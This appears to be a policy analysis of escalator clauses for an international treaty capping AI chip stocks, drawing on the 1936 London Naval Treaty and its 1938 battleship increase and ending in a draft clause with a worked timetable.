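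This clause was very loose. The party did not have to prove anything, wait for anyone's reply or stay under any ceiling. The clause was also unclear about which types of ship counted against each other. American officials disagreed about whether another party's extra light cruisers would entitle the United States to extra heavy ones, and never settled it. A compute treaty would have the same problem if an outsider bought chips suited to running models and a party responded with chips suited to training them.

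After Japan left the 1935–36 conference, the United States, Britain and France signed the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* in March 1936. It dropped the limits on total fleet size but kept limits on individual ships. Battleships could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 14 inches in calibre.

The 1936 London Naval Treaty dealt with outsiders partly through a preset increase in its limit on guns. The limit would rise from 14 inches to 16 if any party to the Washington treaty failed to accept 14 inches by 1 April 1937. Japan did not accept, so the limit rose. The other parties did not have to prove that Japan was building larger guns, and they knew in advance how far the limit would rise.

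Article 25 applied if a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship that broke the limits. A party could then notify the others of the change it wanted and its reasons, and all of them would consult to keep the change as small as possible. Unless they had agreed otherwise, three months after the first notice every party could exceed the limits until the treaty expired, as far as it thought its security required.

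### How the parties used Article 25 in 1938

By early 1938 Western governments suspected that Japan was building battleships of more than 35,000 tons. On 12 February Japan refused to reveal its plans to the United States, according to *EVENTS LEADING UP TO WORLD WAR II*. Japan's explanation was that a country with a weaker navy needed secrecy, according to *NAVY STRENGTH*, a press report from that April.

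American officials knew their case was weak. On 8 March the US State Department (1938) advised its London embassy that using Article 25 was "open to serious objection", because the evidence was not completely convincing. Later that month it still thought Article 26 would be legally safer, but agreed to use Article 25 if the others preferred it. Article 26 covered other changes of circumstances, but it allowed a party to change only its building programme for the current year, not the size limits. The Americans wanted to give Japan's refusal to answer as the reason for the increase, in effect treating the refusal as evidence.

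The United States and Britain gave notice at the start of April, while France held back at first, according to *NAVAL FORCE*. The Times, quoted in *NAVAL EXPANSION*, wrote of a "bare possibility" that events during the three months' "breathing space" would make the increase unnecessary. But on 30 June the three countries raised the limit on battleships to 45,000 tons and left the gun limit at 16 inches, as the First Lord of the Admiralty told the House of Commons (Hansard, 1938).

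The consultation got the Americans to sign a new upper limit in June, though they had not wanted one in March. But the increase also spread, so suspicion of one outsider raised the limit for most of the world's large navies. Britain had separate naval agreements with Germany, the Soviet Union and Poland, and the US State Department recorded British plans to match the change in each. Britain and the Soviet Union signed theirs within a week, according to the Timaru Herald's *NAVAL POLICY* (1938). The record of the *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938) shows that Italy joined in December.

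The suspicion was correct. In November 1937 Japan had laid down the Yamato, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns. The parties therefore acted at least four months after construction began, on evidence they doubted, and their new limit was still far too low to match the ship. Britain suspended the treaty on 3 September 1939, the day it declared war on Germany (US State Department, 1939).

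The clause was not to blame for the arms race. Japan was already outside the treaty, and without Article 25 the other parties would probably have abandoned the limit altogether.

### Leaving on four months' notice

A party could also leave the agreement if it thinks an outsider has become too dangerous. In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a bilateral limit it had agreed with the Soviet Union. President Bush's reason, as Finke notes, was that the treaty hindered defences against "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks".

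Finke would let a party leave an AI agreement after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Four months is the record time for building a frontier data centre, and the short end of Finke's range of 4 to 12 months. A party that gives notice as soon as it learns that an outsider has started building will be free of the limit by the time the outsider can begin training, even if the outsider matches the record.

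Four months is fairly short. In a sample of 86 international agreements that Finke cites, only about 28% had a notice period of four months or less. New START required three months' notice, the 1991 START treaty six months and the Washington treaty two years. Finke accepts that the four-month period would have to change if builders became faster, or if the treaty's limit were low enough for a small, quickly built site to reach it.

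The reasoning works for the treaty Finke has in mind, which limits training runs, because a party that leaves still has its chips and can start a larger run at once. Under a stock cap, a departing party would have to wait out the four-month notice period and then spend at least another four months installing new chips. An outsider growing 3.3-fold a year would grow 2.2-fold in those eight months. The party would need a margin of 2.2 instead of 1.5, and the floor in the worked example would rise from 6 points to about 9. Letting parties build during the notice period, without switching anything on, would remove most of the difference.

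Scher and colleagues propose that a country give 12 months' notice before leaving. They would also make leaving much less attractive by requiring the country to first hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. They want members to stop a dangerous outsider, not leave the agreement to race against it.

Finke would rather have no withdrawal clause either, if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. But leaving the clause out might not keep a determined party in. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a country argue, under strict conditions, that a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances has released it from a treaty. Finke thinks an outsider about to overtake the signatories would be one of the likelier grounds for that argument. An escalator clause is useful because it gives a worried party an option short of leaving.

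### A draft clause

The clause below is written for a stock cap of 2 million H100-equivalents each for the United States and China, the 10 points in the worked example. It uses the three-month consultation from the 1936 treaty and is meant to fix the weaknesses of both London treaties.

1. The clause applies when any holder outside the agreement has more than 1 million H100-equivalents. Chips that belong to a party's own companies do not count, because they are already under that party's cap.
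2. The evidence must cover chips that suppliers have delivered, not announced plans. A technical panel, with members from both parties and from several smaller countries, makes the count and publishes its margin of error.
3. The party that wants an increase notifies the other, and they consult for three months. They must invite the outsider to take part and offer it terms for a freeze.
4. If the consultation fails, each party may raise its cap to 1.5 times the outsider's stock, but by no more than a quarter in any year. The increase ends after 12 months unless the panel finds that the outsider is still above 1 million.

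The trigger is set at 1 million to leave just enough time for the consultation before the floor reaches the cap. With a margin of 1.5, the floor reaches the cap when the outsider has about 1.33 million. An outsider growing 3.3-fold a year takes almost three months to get there from 1 million.

Suppose the outsider has 800,000 H100-equivalents when the parties sign, and keeps growing at that rate.

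| Months after signing | Outsider's stock | What happens |
|---:|---:|---|
| 2 | 1 million | The panel confirms the count and a party gives notice |
| 5 | 1.35 million | Consultation ends and the parties may order chips |
| 7 | 1.6 million | The outsider has doubled its compute, and the parties' cap reaches 2.4 million |
| 9 | 2 million | The first new chips start work |
| 12 | 2.6 million | The outsider has passed 2.5 million, the most the clause allows the parties |

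If the outsider stops at 1.6 million, the clause has worked. The parties would not have needed the increase, because their original 2 million was still larger and the margin was only for further growth. The most useful result of the consultation would therefore be a promise from the outsider to stop, with inspectors to check it. The 1936 treaty, however, required the parties to consult only one another.

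If the outsider keeps growing, the clause fails within a year. Removing the limit of a quarter would let the parties keep up, but their caps would then rise with the outsider's compute, ending the reduction. The clause is much more useful against slow growth, because an outsider growing 1.2-fold a year would take 3.8 years to double. An escalator clause can therefore add to limits on chip supply but cannot replace them.

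### False alarms

Estimates of hidden chips are often too imprecise for a fixed trigger. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million chips have been smuggled into China, so its estimate can't show whether a trigger of 1 million has been reached. The parties could require only weak evidence to start talks and much stronger evidence to add chips. For example, a best estimate above 1 million would start talks, but the parties could add chips only if the low end of the range was above 1 million.

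An outsider may still refuse to answer, as Japan did. It would gain from secrecy if its silence never counted against it. But if silence alone justified an increase, a party could get one by asking a question insulting enough to be refused. As a compromise, silence could lower the standard of proof without removing the need for proof, so that the panel could rely on its best estimate if the outsider had turned inspectors away.

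### A party that helps an ally trip the trigger

Washington could approve a large sale that takes a friendly government past 1 million H100-equivalents, then claim an increase in the cap. Both parties would get the same higher cap, but the United States could fill it faster. American companies could buy 500,000 H100-equivalents within months. At the rate estimated for 2026, Huawei would need 1.4 to 3.6 years to make that many, even if it sold them to nobody else.

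The 1936 treaty had rules against this manoeuvre. A party could not sell or give its warships to a foreign navy. Its shipyards could not build an oversized ship for anyone, and the party had to report any warship built there for a country outside the treaty. A compute treaty could require parties to report every large chip sale to an outsider, and forbid any sale that would take the buyer above the trigger. A party that broke the rule would lose its right to an increase, while the other party would keep its own.

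The rule would have to cover financing and cloud contracts as well as chips. Otherwise a party could pay for an ally's data centre and have someone else supply the chips.

### Late detection

The timetable leaves no room for delay. If the panel notices three months late that the outsider has passed the trigger, the first new chips start running in month 12. By then the outsider has 2.6 million H100-equivalents and the parties have 2 million. To make up for the delay, the trigger would have to be about 740,000 H100-equivalents, which is less than the outsider had when the parties signed.

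Searching for data centres would probably make such delays worse. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced about 78% of the world's frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but its search of large facilities had located only 15%. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than hunting for secret data centres. With monthly reports from the few companies that make the chips or their memory, the panel could spot a large order before the chips were installed.

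The parties could also respond faster if each kept some surplus chips in sealed storage, watched by the other's inspectors. Each could then bring its chips back into use in weeks instead of months, which would allow a lower cap or a later trigger. But either party could also seize its chips back and use them against the other, so the storage would have to be somewhere that neither could enter quickly.

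### Increases that never end

The 1938 increase had no end date. Article 25 let a party exceed the limits for the rest of the treaty's life, and the protocol replaced 35,000 tons with 45,000. Changes under Article 26, by contrast, lasted only for the current year. The draft clause follows Article 26 in setting an end date, but this would be hard to enforce. After a year, companies would be using the extra chips and would lobby to keep them, and each party would wait for the other to give them up first.

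An increase in AI chips would be easier to reverse than an increase in battleships, because a chip is usually useful for only a few years, while the 1936 treaty did not treat a battleship as old until it had served for 26. The parties could end an increase by not replacing chips as they wore out, so neither would have to destroy working hardware. To add compute quickly, they could at first rent it from data centres in a smaller member country, then let the contracts lapse when the outsider fell back below the trigger.
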